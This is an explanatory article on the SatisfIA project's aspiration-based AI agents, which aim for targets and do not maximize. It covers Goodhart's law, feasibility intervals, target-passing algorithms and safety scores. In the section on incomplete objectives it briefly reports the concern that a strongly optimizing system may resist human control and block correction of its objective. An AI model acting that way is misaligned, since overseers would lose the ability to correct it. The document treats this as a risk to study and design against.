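# Simon Fischer and the SatisfIA project on AI agents that meet targets instead of maximizing

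## Who proposed these agents, and why they should not maximize

SatisfIA is a research project that designs AI agents to bring some quantity to a target, such as "an expected 26 apples" or "between 24 and 28", rather than make it as large as possible. Its members call such a target an aspiration. They argue that an agent with an aspiration is less likely to take extreme actions than a maximizer, which searches for the action with the highest expected value of some objective.

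Simon Fischer, an independent researcher in Cologne, helped work out SatisfIA's theory. In 2023 Fischer took part in AI Safety Camp, a programme where volunteers do part-time research in teams. Fischer's team, led by Jeremy Gillen, studied soft optimization, meaning methods that limit how strongly an agent optimizes an objective. The team published its findings that June in *AISC team report* (Fischer, benjaminko and colleagues, 2023). Fischer later said the work took about ten hours a week and described the team as beginners who spent much of the time learning the subject. The next spring, *How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) proposed a way to get acceptable outputs from a powerful optimizing system that its users do not trust. SatisfIA's website lists Fischer under "overall theory" and "information theory", and Fischer's forum profile includes the first two posts of the project's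 main series, which came out in April 2024. That August, *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extended the project's method to several quantities at once. A slightly corrected version came out on 25 February 2025.

### How the project began

The idea predates Fischer's involvement. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, supervised Clément Dumas's bachelor's internship, documented on Dumas's page *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error how much reward its actions bring. Heitzig and Dumas modified standard reinforcement learning algorithms so that the agent would aim for a set amount of reward.

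This worked on simple problems, where the agent repeatedly picks one of several slot machines, but fell short on harder ones. Dumas explains why in *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*. A maximizer only has to rank the best action first, so its estimates can be far off as long as the best action has the highest one. An agent with a target of 26 apples needs to estimate accurately how many apples each action will bring. Early in training the estimates were too low, so the agent collected as much reward as it could at the start of each episode and overshot its target. Later in training it learned to compensate by avoiding reward towards the end of the episode.

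These problems came from the learning algorithms, and Heitzig wanted to study how the agent makes decisions. After discussions with other safety researchers and comments from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Heitzig switched to planning, where the agent receives a finished world model and uses it to calculate what to do. The team reports that this worked much better. By spring 2024, about a dozen people were working on the project for a few hours a week through AI Safety Camp and SPAR, a mentoring programme for safety research. Heitzig has since advertised a camp project on a different approach, "safety by empowerment".

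### Maximizing and Goodhart's law

In the project's usage, an agent is any machine that receives observations and chooses actions using a decision algorithm, such as a household robot or a government's AI adviser. The agent's world model describes which states can follow each action, and with what probability. Its policy sets how likely it is to take each action in each state. The expected value of a quantity is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an agent that brings home 20 apples half of the time and 32 the other half brings home an expected 26. An objective function assigns a number to every outcome, and a maximizer searches for the action that makes the expected value of this number as high as possible. The definition requires this search because, for any behaviour, one can construct a function after the fact that the behaviour maximizes.

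Goodhart's law is the observation that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose an agent does the shopping for a household, and whoever wrote its objective function included the value of bread and cheese but forgot medicine. A careless shopper might come home with some money left over, but a thorough maximizer spends the whole budget on bread and cheese, leaving nothing for medicine, because its objective function gives no value to any other use of the money.

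The 2023 camp team analysed a subtler version, in which the objective is complete but inexact. Write U for the value that the objective gives an action, V for the action's true value, and E for the error, so that U = V + E. Even if the errors average zero over all actions, the action that the agent picks is on average worse than its score, because an action can score highest by being good or by having a large positive error, and the search selects for both. How much worse depends on how often very large errors occur. In one of the team's examples, some actions had far noisier scores than others, and the actions with the highest scores had an expected true value close to that of an average action, while actions with quite modest scores did much better.

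*AISC team report* also contains the best argument for maximizing. An agent with correct beliefs about its own errors would discount suspiciously high scores, so maximizing expected value would still be its best choice. The team answered that no real agent has such beliefs. An agent's designers have to supply its initial assumptions about how reliable the objective is, and they have the least data about the unusual actions that a strong search finds. If those assumptions are wrong, the discounted scores are still a flawed proxy, and Goodhart's law applies to maximizing them too.

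Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a sharper result for incomplete objectives in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They modelled a world with limited resources and an objective that includes only some of the attributes people care about. If the optimization converges, every attribute left out of the objective ends up at its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) extends this concern to general-purpose agents. It argues that strong optimization favours whatever keeps high scores within reach, including resistance to human control, so the system may also block attempts to correct the objective.

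### The case against maximizing

Jacobs (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 1. Informal introduction*, writing with Fischer and other members of the project, starts from the concerns that artificial general intelligence may be inevitable and that there may be no objective function it could safely maximize. The authors take the first concern as given and offer four reasons for the second.

The first reason is that a function that captures every relevant ethical consideration may not exist, since philosophers disagree about whether there are moral truths at all. Second, people have tried for a very long time to agree on universal values, and there is little reason to expect them to succeed before the machines are built. Third, even if someone had the right function in mind, they would still have to write it in a form that a computer can evaluate. Fourth, a specification of human values might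 be so complicated that nobody could check whether the agent follows it.

The first two reasons apply only to an objective meant to cover everything people care about. A function for winning at chess, for example, needs no theory of ethics. Goodhart's law is also necessary to the argument, because a powerful agent pursuing a narrow objective endangers whatever that objective omits. Dima and colleagues make a more modest case, which does not require a safe objective to be impossible. They write that many tasks do not fit naturally into a single number, that preferences are hard to learn and to combine across different people, and that maximizing a misspecified objective can have harmful side effects.

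"Damages from misaligned optimization", a July 2024 appendix to the project's posts, examines how bad it is to maximize an objective that is somewhat wrong. It contains two small models.

In the first, an agent spends a fixed budget for a household. The household's true utility is the sum, over all goods, of c × log x, where x is the amount of a good and c is how much the household values it. The best plan divides the money in proportion to these values. In the appendix's example, the true values of goods A and B are 3 and 6, so two thirds of the budget should go to B. The agent estimates them at 0.2 and 1.2, so it puts six sevenths into B. In general, the lost utility equals the sum of the true values times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated shares, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. As the estimate for a good that the household values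 approaches zero, as with the forgotten medicine, the loss grows without limit.

The authors then simulated many households and many faulty estimates, and ranked random spending plans by estimated and by true utility. The results depended on the size of the errors. With a spread of 1 (the standard deviation of the logarithm of the error), plans with a higher estimated rank were better on average all the way to the top, so the agent was right to maximize. With a spread of 3, true quality rose with estimated rank until about the 95th percentile and then dropped sharply, so a plan at the 95th percentile was better than the plan that looked best. The authors add that, as they understand it, an agent that knew the spread of its errors would avoid this effect even when the spread is 3.

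The second model is closer to the way developers train AI systems on human judgements. A person ranks 20 example states of the world, with some mistakes, and the agent reconstructs a utility function from the ranking. In about a quarter of 100 simulations, the state the agent rated best out of 1,000 was actually among the worst 200. The authors compare this with the 20% expected from a random pick, but with only 100 runs, a gap of five percentage points could easily be due to chance. The agent's top choice was also among the best 100 states in about a quarter of the runs, compared with 10% for a random pick. In this model, maximizing is a gamble that can turn out very well or very badly, which is alarming enough if the bad outcomes are irreversible. Neither model includes an agent with an aspiration, so the appendix supports the criticism of maximizers but doesn't test the proposed alternative.

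### The working hypotheses

The project builds on six working hypotheses, numbered III to VIII because they follow the two concerns. The authors ask readers to accept them as premises to see what follows, not necessarily to believe them. They call the work exploratory, with no clear conclusions yet, and say that opinions within the team vary widely.

Hypothesis III, the central one, is that nobody should allow a generally intelligent agent to maximize any function of the state of the world or of its course over time. This rules out the conventional design whatever the function is, even if it is a sincere attempt to represent human welfare. The agent may still optimize functions of its own policy, for instance by making its choices as random as its task permits (maximizing entropy, in the information-theoretic sense), because such functions give it no preferred condition of the world to push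 towards. The authors acknowledge that an agent could follow this rule and still get somebody else to do the maximizing, but they set that problem aside for now.

Under hypothesis IV, programmers must write the core decision algorithm by hand, because training might unintentionally produce a maximizer. That excludes any system in which a single large neural network both represents the world and decides what to do. Under hypothesis V, the researchers postpone learning. They start the agent with a fixed and sufficiently good world model and deal with the errors of actual world models later. They chose this order of work after the experience with Dumas's algorithms, and they accept that a real agent would have to learn.

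Hypothesis VI holds that there are useful safety criteria that make no reference to particular human values, such as how much an action changes the environment or how unusual it is. If it is false, the project faces the specification problem again, since it would need a theory of value to tell a safe action from a dangerous one. Hypothesis VII requires guarantees about the agent's performance and behaviour, which excludes designs that one can only test. Hypothesis VIII is about computing time. An agent with 10 actions in each of 20 states has 10^20 policies that assign one action to every state, so any method that has to search a sizeable part of them is useless in practice. The authors want step-by-step calculations of the kind existing planning algorithms use.

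### What a target gains

The claim that no safe objective is known does not show that agents should have targets, because somebody has to specify the targets too. *SatisfIA*, the project's call for volunteers at AI Safety Camp, gives the example of a butler asked to make 100 to 150 ml of tea at 70 to 80°C, in at most ten minutes, for at most a dollar, with at least 95% probability. The order leaves out nearly everything the householder cares about, just as an objective function would. Targets do not remove moral disagreement either. The project's website suggests that a climate-managing system should keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP, and people can disagree about those limits as bitterly as about any welfare function.

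Aiming for a target is safer than maximizing when the agent's objective is misspecified. A maximizer uses up whatever its objective omits for as long as doing so raises its score even slightly. Heitzig has used Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own model to show that an agent that only has to reach a middling score exploits the omitted attributes less, which leaves people better off. Usually only one policy, or a few nearly equivalent ones, maximizes a given function, but a great many meet a moderate target, so designers can have the agent choose among them with safety in mind.

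The fourth argument, about verification, favors targets less than it seems to. Programmers can also write a maximizer by hand and check that it maximizes the function they gave it. The project's agents are easier to check because they use the hand-written algorithm of hypothesis IV and their tasks are simple.

The absolute ban in hypothesis III therefore has somewhat weaker support than the general worry about maximizing. In the project's own simulations, maximizing is the better policy when the errors in the objective are small. The ban makes most sense as a precaution, for agents so powerful that a mistake would be irreparable and for objectives whose errors nobody can measure in advance. Heitzig considers giving up maximization necessary for safety but by no means sufficient. It is not sufficient because a user who sets the target at the highest achievable value still gets a maximizer,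 and an agent asked for an expected 26 apples can meet that target by tossing a coin between getting none and getting 52.

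## How the agent meets its target

The coin toss between no apples and 52 is an example of a method that can meet any reachable target on average. SatisfIA's researchers prove that it works but reject it as dangerous. They propose an algorithm that reaches the same average through more moderate actions.

### States, actions and feasibility intervals

The agent plans with a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. The project's version has finitely many states and actions and is acyclic, meaning that the agent never returns to a state after leaving it. The agent can still revisit a place if its states include the time, since being at the market at nine and being there at ten are then different states. An episode, meaning one run of a task, ends when the agent reaches a terminal state.

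Such models normally include a reward function for the agent to maximize. SatisfIA replaces it with an evaluation metric, a quantity relevant to the task, such as a household's stock of apples or the global mean temperature. More of this quantity is not necessarily better. The team calls the change in the metric during one step Delta, and the sum of all Deltas in an episode the Total. In its simplest form, an aspiration is a number that the expected Total should equal. In the project's running example, a household eats 21 apples a week and likes to have five in reserve, so each week it asks its robot for 26 apples minus the number it still has.

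Before acting, the agent works out which targets it can reach. For every state s it calculates Vmax(s), the highest expected Total it can still obtain from there, and for every action a it calculates Qmax(s, a), the highest expected Total it can obtain after taking that action. Two equations, known as Bellman equations, define these numbers in terms of each other:

Qmax(s, a) = the average of Delta(s, a, s′) + Vmax(s′) over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities

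Vmax(s) = the largest Qmax(s, a) among the available actions

Vmax is 0 in terminal states, so the agent can start there and work backwards. It finds the lowest expected Totals, Vmin and Qmin, the same way, with "smallest" in place of "largest". A state's feasibility interval runs from Vmin(s) to Vmax(s), and an action's runs from Qmin(s, a) to Qmax(s, a).

No policy can reach a target outside the starting state's interval. An agent can meet a target inside it almost trivially. If the target lies a fraction p of the way from Vmin to Vmax, the agent maximizes the metric for the whole episode with probability p and otherwise minimizes it, so the expected Total equals the target. But the team points out that if this agent had to restore the pre-industrial climate, measured by global mean temperature, it might make a weighted random choice between causing an ice age and setting off a runaway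 greenhouse effect.

The agent could also choose at random, at every step, between the action with the highest Qmax and the one with the lowest Qmin. Some fixed probability would give the right average, but it is unclear how to calculate it. The Total might be less extreme than before, but every action would still be extreme.

### The basic algorithm

The team's own method, Algorithm 1, passes the target along from step to step. On reaching a state, the agent holds a state-aspiration, which is the expected Total it still has to bring about from there. It then goes through five steps:

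1. It gives every available action an action-aspiration, the target it would hold after choosing that action. This is the state-aspiration itself if it lies within the action's feasibility interval, and otherwise the nearest end of that interval. The team calls this clipping.
2. It picks an under-achieving action, whose action-aspiration is no higher than the state-aspiration, and an over-achieving action, whose action-aspiration is no lower.
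3. It calculates how likely each of the two must be for their action-aspirations to average out to the state-aspiration.
4. It draws one of the two actions with these probabilities, takes it, and observes the next state.
5. It rescales the target. If the action-aspiration was a fraction λ of the way up the action's interval, the new state-aspiration is the same fraction λ of the way up the new state's interval.

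The agent may choose any suitable pair in step 2, which leaves room for safety considerations.

Suppose a robot at home has a target of 2.5 apples. It can walk to the market, take a bus that gets there before closing time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. The market sells apples in packs of three, and the robot can buy one pack or two, so the feasibility interval there is 3 to 6. Walking has the same interval, the bus has 2 to 4, and staying at home always gives 0. Clipping the target to these intervals gives action-aspirations of 3 for walking, 2.5 for the bus and 0 for staying at home.

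If the robot picks staying and walking as its pair, it has to walk with probability 5/6, since 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. When it walks, it arrives with a target of 3 and buys one pack.

If the robot picks the bus as the over-achieving action, it takes the bus for certain, because the bus matches the target exactly. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the robot reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. It then buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. The robot's behavior at the market depends on how it got there, so it has to remember its current target as well as its location.

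The table compares these two plans with the trivial method. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

| Plan | No apples | 3 apples | 6 apples | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home or walk | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Take the bus | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2.5 | 4.25 |
| Maximize or minimize throughout | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

Staying or walking has the lowest variance possible when the robot can only bring home 0, 3 or 6 apples. Taking the bus has more than three times that variance, although it was the only action that matched the target without clipping. Algorithm 1 treats the plans as equally good because it controls only the average.

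For the weekly shopping this hardly matters, since a shortfall in one week raises the next week's order. According to a reply in the comments on *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, an agent can be expected to meet its goals on average over many tasks if chance events in different tasks are sufficiently independent and the possible returns are bounded. This averaging doesn't help with a task that happens only once or whose failure is irreversible. Dima and colleagues give a recursive formula for the variance of the Total, which an agent could use to favour steadier plans, but using it requires knowing how the agent will behave in all later steps.

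### Why the guarantee holds

The team proved that Algorithm 1 makes the expected Total equal the target whenever the world model predicts transitions correctly and the target lies in the starting state's feasibility interval. The proof works backwards from the terminal states, where the only feasible target is 0 and the agent receives 0. For any earlier state, the team assumed that the agent meets its target on average from every possible next state.

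Each possible next state s′ gets the target Vmin(s′) + λ × (Vmax(s′) − Vmin(s′)), with the same λ for all. By the Bellman equations, adding the Delta for each transition and taking the average gives Qmin(s, a) + λ × (Qmax(s, a) − Qmin(s, a)). The agent chose λ so that this equals the action-aspiration. The probabilities from step 3 make the two action-aspirations average to the state-aspiration. So the agent also meets its target from the earlier state, and the same argument applies to each state before that, back to the start.

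The rescaling has to be linear for this to work, because a linear rule preserves averages. With a nonlinear rule, the average of the new targets would generally differ from the agent's original target.

The agent rescales its target rather than subtracting what it has already received. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* explains that subtraction can leave a remainder that is out of reach. The robot on the bus has received nothing by the time it arrives, so subtraction would leave its target at 2.5 at a market where the minimum is 3. It would buy one pack, and since it misses the market a third of the time, it would average only two apples. Rescaling raises the target to 3.75 on arrival, which makes up for the trips that end with nothing. When the outcome of every action is certain, the two rules give the same result.

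The guarantee depends heavily on the accuracy of the world model. If the bus really arrives in time on only half of its trips, the robot still aims for 3.75 apples at the market and averages 1.875. The theorem doesn't limit how far the average can be from the target when the model is slightly wrong.

Dumas's learning agents, whose estimates were low, ran into this problem in practice. In two of the test environments, subtraction did as well after 100,000 training steps as after a million, while rescaling needed a million to match it.

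### Intervals instead of exact targets

Few tasks need an exact average, so Algorithm 2 accepts an interval, such as 2 to 3 apples. It guarantees that the expected Total falls inside the interval if the world model is correct and the whole interval is feasible.

The agent gives each action a target interval, which is the interval closest to the state's target that fits inside the action's feasibility interval. It is as wide as the state's target, or narrower if the feasibility interval is narrower. The agent then picks two actions, one whose target has a midpoint at or below that of the state's target and one whose midpoint is at or above it. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average midpoint equal the state's. The published formula for these probabilities has a misprint, as its last term should refer to the over-achieving action. After acting, the agent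 rescales both ends of the chosen action's target. Since no action has a wider target than the state, every mixture of acceptable results is acceptable.

With a target of 2 to 3 apples, walking gets the interval 3 to 4 and staying at home gets 0. The midpoints are 3.5 and 0, so the robot walks with probability 5/7 and still averages exactly 2.5 apples. Algorithm 2 always brings the expected Total to the midpoint of the initial interval, because both the mixing and the rescaling preserve midpoints. Using an interval as the target changes which actions the agent takes and how often, but it doesn't let the average result vary.

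### Several metrics at once

Most errands involve more than one quantity. Dima and colleagues give the example of buying ten oranges or apples, in any combination, for at most one euro per item. This target restricts three metrics together: oranges, apples and money. With d metrics, the target is a convex region of d-dimensional space, which means that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The agent has to bring the expected Totals into this region.

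The feasibility intervals also become convex regions, which can have complicated shapes. *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, a short preview of this work, sketched a way to replace these regions with simplices, which are triangles when there are two metrics and tetrahedra when there are three. With d metrics, the corners of a simplex are the expected Totals of d + 1 reference policies. With a single metric, the simplex is an interval, and the maximizing and minimizing policies can serve as the two reference policies.

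A simplex usually covers only part of what is feasible, so the guarantee holds for targets that overlap the starting state's simplex. Dima and colleagues prove that suitable reference policies exist for every feasible target, and that policies with one fixed action per state are enough.

In each state, the agent draws one candidate action freely from the available actions. It also draws one candidate for each corner of the simplex, chosen to shift the expected Totals towards that corner. Since the corners surround the centre of the target, these corrective actions can balance each other, and some mixture of the candidates always puts the expected Totals inside the target. Among these mixtures, the agent calculates the one that makes the freely drawn action most likely.

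After acting, the agent updates its target using the linear map that sends the corners of the action's simplex to the corners of the new state's simplex. The preview applied this map to the whole target region. Dima and colleagues note that the mapped regions can average out to something larger than the original target, which would break the guarantee. They map only the region's centre, then shrink the region until it fits into the new simplex. Cutting off the parts that stick out instead would preserve more leeway, but each cut can add corners and slow down later calculations.

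Shrinking the interval can also give the agent more freedom in its next action. In the example with a target of 2 to 3 apples, suppose walking is the freely chosen action and staying at home is the correction. If the robot assigns walking the interval 3 to 4, it can walk with probability at most 3/4, because a higher probability would push the upper end of the combined interval above 3. If it assigns walking the single value 3, it can walk every time but has no leeway left at the market. Dima and colleagues suggest a schedule that uses up the leeway evenly over the episode.

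Extra metrics can also limit risks that a target for the average doesn't. A probability is the expected value of a quantity that is 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so an aspiration can include upper and lower limits on the probabilities of events. A household could ask for an average of 2.5 apples and at most a 20% chance of getting none. That would exclude the bus plan, which fails a third of the time, and allow the plan of staying or walking.

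### Computing time

Preparing for an episode takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions, each a combination of a state, an action and a next state. The agent with 20 states and 10 actions, which had 10^20 policies to search, has at most 4,000 transitions. If the target region is a simplex, the time needed to choose an action or update the target doesn't depend on the number of states. Choosing an action takes time of order d⁴ × |A| × L, where |A| is the number of actions and L reflects the numerical precision, and updating the target takes time of order d³ × L.

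The method is therefore fast relative to the size of the model, but a detailed model of the world could have too many transitions to visit even once. Dima and colleagues suggest that learning algorithms could approximate the values of the reference policies in such cases, but the method would then depend on accurate estimates, which was also a problem for Dumas's agents.

The complexity results also exclude the number of rounds needed to find the reference policies. The search starts from a feasible point inside the target. Each round looks for a policy whose expected Totals lie in a chosen direction from that point, then picks a new direction pointing away from the results so far. The search stops once the results surround the point. Dima and colleagues conjecture that the average number of rounds grows in proportion to d, but could not prove it.

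To test the conjecture, they ran 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics from one to eight. The environments had ten steps, with two actions per state, two possible outcomes per action, and random Deltas between 0 and 1. The average number of rounds was always below 2d + 1, the number expected if the results lay in random directions. However, the target was 5 in every metric, which is about what an agent acting at random would get in ten steps. A target in the middle of the feasible region is easy to surround, so the simulations provide little evidence about targets near its edge.

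### Targets at the edge of an interval

An agent designed to avoid maximizing still calculates how to maximize and minimize its metric, usually only to see which targets are feasible. But when clipping moves a target to the end of an action's feasibility interval, the agent can meet the new target only by maximizing or minimizing from then on. For example, the robot that walks to the market with a target of 3 apples has to minimize the number of apples it gets for the rest of its trip. Buying a single pack is harmless, but an agent managing the climate could push the temperature as low as it can.

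The team acknowledges the problem and suggests defining the intervals with two more moderate reference policies. The guarantee still holds, because the argument by Dima and colleagues works for any reference policies, but the agent can then promise only targets between the two policies' results. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* describes one way to construct such policies, which is to aim at each step for a fixed fraction of the way from the worst available action to the best. It is hard to know in advance how moderate such a policy will be. Dumas found that the reward rose in proportion to the fraction in the slot-machine task, but roughly with the square of the fraction in a boat-racing game, and warns that a policy with a fraction below 1 might still come close to maximizing.

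The agent could rescale the state-aspiration into each action's interval, as it does in step 5, instead of clipping. The team rejected this because it makes results needlessly erratic. Suppose an agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and has a target of one apple. With clipping, it always ends up with exactly one. If it rescales instead, it buys an apple with 50% probability each day, so half of the time it ends up with none or two.

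Target intervals also reduce the problem. With a target of 2 to 3 apples, the robot that walks to the market aims for an average of 3.5 there. It therefore buys a second pack one time in six and no longer acts as a minimizer. This raises the variance of the whole plan from 1.25 to about 3.4.

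## How the agent chooses among acceptable actions

The guarantee on the expected Total holds for any suitable pair of actions, so the agent can use other criteria to pick the pair. Heitzig (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 3. Performance and safety criteria, and aspiration intervals*, says the core question is how to use this freedom, and proposes scoring actions for risk and making low-risk actions more likely.

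### How much freedom a target leaves

If the shopping robot ignores how it got to the market, its policy consists of three probabilities: that it walks, that it takes the bus, and that it buys two packs once there. Each policy is then a point in three-dimensional space. Only one point maximizes the number of apples, the one where the robot always walks and always buys two packs. The policies that yield an expected 2.5 apples form a curved surface, and those that yield between 2 and 3 form a solid region.

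If the space of policies has n dimensions, then typically the maximizing policies form a set of low dimension, those that hit an exact target a set of dimension n − 1, and those that land in an interval a set of full dimension n. A policy drawn at random has zero probability of hitting an exact target but some chance of landing in an interval. Heitzig considers exact targets potentially dangerous because only very precise policies can meet them.

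A larger set of successful policies does not necessarily contain a larger share of safe ones. Suppose a task has one best policy and 1,000 acceptable ones, of which 900 do serious harm. An agent that picks an acceptable policy at random has a 90% chance of doing serious harm, and a maximizer does better if the best policy is harmless. The extra policies are useful only if the agent can tell the 100 harmless ones from the rest. Heitzig made a similar point in a comment, writing that unsafe ways to meet a target may not be rare enough for plain random choice to be safe.

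### Scores that look one step ahead

The simplest score is the squared deviation of aspiration, or SDA. Write E(s) for the state-aspiration and E(s, a) for the action-aspiration:

SDA(s, a) = (E(s, a) − E(s))² / (Vmax(s) − Vmin(s))²

SDA is a performance criterion meant to keep the Total steady. The variance of the Total is at least the average squared distance of the two action-aspirations from the state-aspiration, weighted by the actions' probabilities. For the robot that stays at home or walks, this minimum is 1/6 × 6.25 + 5/6 × 0.25 = 1.25, which equals the plan's variance. Taking the bus matches the target of 2.5 apples, so its SDA is 0, the best possible score. Minimizing SDA would therefore make the robot take the bus, although that plan has a higher variance of 4.25.

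Two safety criteria are meant to detect extreme actions. The squared extremity of aspiration, SEA, depends on λ, the fraction of the way up the action's feasibility interval at which its target lies. The squared extremity of Delta, SED, depends on μ, the position of the action's expected Delta between the lowest and the highest expected Delta currently available:

SEA(s, a) = 4 × (λ − 1/2)²

SED(s, a) = 4 × (μ − 1/2)²

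Both scores are 0 in the middle of the range and 1 at either end.

Heitzig tests the scores on a harvest example, which also appears in *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, the SatisfIA project's summary of the series. An agent has seven days to bring home 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. Harvesting two apples a day would be enough, but none of the scores leads the agent to do that.

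| Rule | Apples harvested, day by day |
|---|---|
| Minimize SEA | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Minimize SED | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| Minimize SEA + SED, published calculation | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more by day 7 |
| Minimize SEA + SED, full formulas | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, then 4 and 5 in either order |

On the first day, an action that harvests a apples has a feasibility interval from a − 36 to a + 36, because the agent can eat or harvest up to 36 apples in the remaining six days. The middle of this interval is a, so the agent minimizes SEA by choosing the a closest to 14, which is six. It harvests six apples again on the second day and two on the third, and then it rests. If it minimizes SED instead, it prefers a Delta of zero, so it does nothing for as long as it can still reach 14. It then has to harvest two apples on the fifth day and six on each of the last two.

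The published calculation for the sum compares (14 − a)² + a² for different values of a, but omits the scaling in the two formulas. With the scaling, the first day's sum is (14 − a)²/1296 + a²/36, which is lowest at a = 0. The agent then starts slowly and never harvests the maximum of six. The example is therefore weaker evidence against adding the scores than it appears, but it shows how much the outcome depends on their relative weight.

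According to Heitzig, these failures occur because the scores do not account for later actions. Under SED, a day of rest counts as perfectly moderate even when it forces the agent to harvest the maximum at the end of the week.

### Scores that look further ahead

Disordering potential measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world if it malfunctioned or tried to cause chaos. It is based on Shannon entropy, the average of −log(probability) over the possible outcomes. Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain and log n when n outcomes are equally likely. The disordering potential H(s) of a state s is the highest entropy any policy could give the sequence of states that follows.

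Dima and colleagues calculate it backwards from the terminal states, where it is 0. If an action leads to the next state s′ with probability P(s′), then

H(s, a) = the average of −log P(s′) + H(s′) over the possible next states

An agent that takes each action with probability p(a) produces a total entropy equal to the sum of p(a) × (H(s, a) − log p(a)). The researchers look for the probabilities that make this sum as large as possible while adding up to 1. At the maximum, H(s, a) − log p(a) must be the same for every action, so p(a) is proportional to exp(H(s, a)). Dividing by the sum of these exponentials makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the entropy becomes

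H(s) = log of the sum of exp(H(s, a)) over the available actions

Suppose an episode ends after one more action, and the agent has two to choose from. The first has only one possible outcome, so its H(s, a) is 0. The second has four equally likely outcomes, so its H(s, a) is log 4. The disordering potential is log(1 + 4) = log 5. The agent would reach it by taking the second action with probability 4/5, which makes all five outcomes equally likely.

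This is correct only if the five outcomes are different states. If the certain outcome is also one of the other four, the highest possible entropy is log 4, but the formula still gives log 5. It also counts the randomness of the agent's choice of action, even when the choice doesn't affect the world, so a machine with two buttons that do the same thing would score higher than a machine with one.

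An action can also be harmful and entirely predictable. DeepMind (2017) designed a puzzle in which an agent must push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where the box gets stuck, or to the right, which takes more steps but lets the agent put the box back later. The outcome of each push is certain. If anything, pushing the box into the corner should have the lower entropy, since a stuck box leaves fewer possible sequences of states.

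Penalizing disorder could also encourage the agent to control its surroundings. An article on AIhub describes SMiRL, a method that trains agents to minimize surprise. In environments that become more disordered on their own, these agents have to take coordinated action to keep things predictable. SatisfIA's agent would not have low entropy as its goal, but its score includes randomness from every source, so an action that stops people from behaving unpredictably would look safer.

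Heitzig also proposes terminal state distance, the expected distance between the world's initial state and its state at the end of the episode. Unlike disordering potential, it depends on what the agent will do, so the calculation has to follow the agent's policy and targets through all later steps.

This score misses any harm that leaves no trace in the final state, and it counts changes that other people make, which gives the agent a reason to prevent those changes. The designer also has to decide how to measure distance. If distance is the number of squares the box has moved, both pushes in DeepMind's puzzle score the same unless the agent later puts the box back. A distance that treats a stuck box as worse would solve this, but the designer has to decide that being stuck matters. Such decisions bring back some of the value judgements that hypothesis VI was meant to avoid.

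Dima and colleagues suggest a third criterion: how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each action contributes the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability of taking it to the default policy's probability, and the agent adds up the expected contributions over the rest of the episode. The agent scores the current action before computing its own probability of taking it, so it uses an estimate, such as 1/3 when there is one metric. An action that people take half of the time then contributes log(2/3), or about −0.4, while one that they take 1% of the time contributes about 3.5.

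The score can only be as good as the default. If most people push the box into the corner because it is quicker, the agent has a reason to do the same. In an emergency nobody has faced before, the right action may score as the riskiest.

The farsighted criteria also differ in how much computation they need. Disordering potential depends only on the state, so the agent can calculate it once for the whole world model. The other two also depend on how the agent will behave later, which can vary because the agent can reach the same state with different targets. A supplement by Dima and colleagues contains a version of their algorithm that calculates the probabilities of all actions before drawing one, and its running time is still proportional to the number of actions. If the agent has to learn about its environment, it needs another round of learning for the farsighted scores, and the entropy-based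 ones require estimates of the transition probabilities.

### Combining the scores

The simplest way to combine several scores is a weighted sum, but then a very good result on one criterion can make up for a terrible one on another. To limit such trade-offs, Heitzig suggests a formula borrowed from economics. With scores L₁, L₂ and so on between 0 and 1, and weights b₁, b₂ and so on that add up to 1, the combined score is

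L = 1 − (b₁(1 − L₁)^ρ + b₂(1 − L₂)^ρ + …)^(1/ρ)

For ρ = 1, L is the weighted sum. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, L approaches the worst of the individual scores. For example, with equal weights, an action with scores of 0 and 0.9 has a weighted sum of 0.45, so it looks safer than an action that scores 0.5 on both criteria. With ρ = −1, the first action's score rises to about 0.82 while the second's stays at 0.5, so the second looks safer.

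Alternatively, the agent can apply the criteria one after another as filters. It might first keep only the actions whose scores on the most important criterion fall in the lowest tenth of the range between the best and worst scores, then filter those actions by the next criterion. The order of the filters matters, as the weights do in a sum, because an action removed by one filter can't return, however well it scores on later criteria.

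### Why the agent chooses at random

Heitzig, like Dima and colleagues, recommends a softmin choice, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(−β × L), where L is the action's combined score. Heitzig advises against always taking the action with the lowest score because the designers may have forgotten some aspect of safety, and strictly minimizing an incomplete score is the same as maximizing a misspecified objective. With a large β, the agent almost always takes the lowest-scoring action, and with a β near zero, the scores hardly affect its choice. Designers can set β by dividing a fixed number η by the difference between the highest and lowest scores, which makes the safest-looking action always e^η times as likely as the riskiest-looking one.

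Those odds have to be long if the agent makes many decisions. Suppose ten actions all match the target. Nine have a score of 0, and one, which is catastrophic, has a score of 1. With odds of 20 to 1, the agent has about a 0.55% chance of taking the catastrophic action. Over 1,000 such decisions, it will almost certainly take it at least once. Odds of about 11,000 to 1 would reduce the risk over 1,000 decisions to about 1%, and a filter would eliminate it. So a softmin choice can limit dangers that are reflected in the scores, provided the designers choose the odds carefully or filter out the worst actions first.

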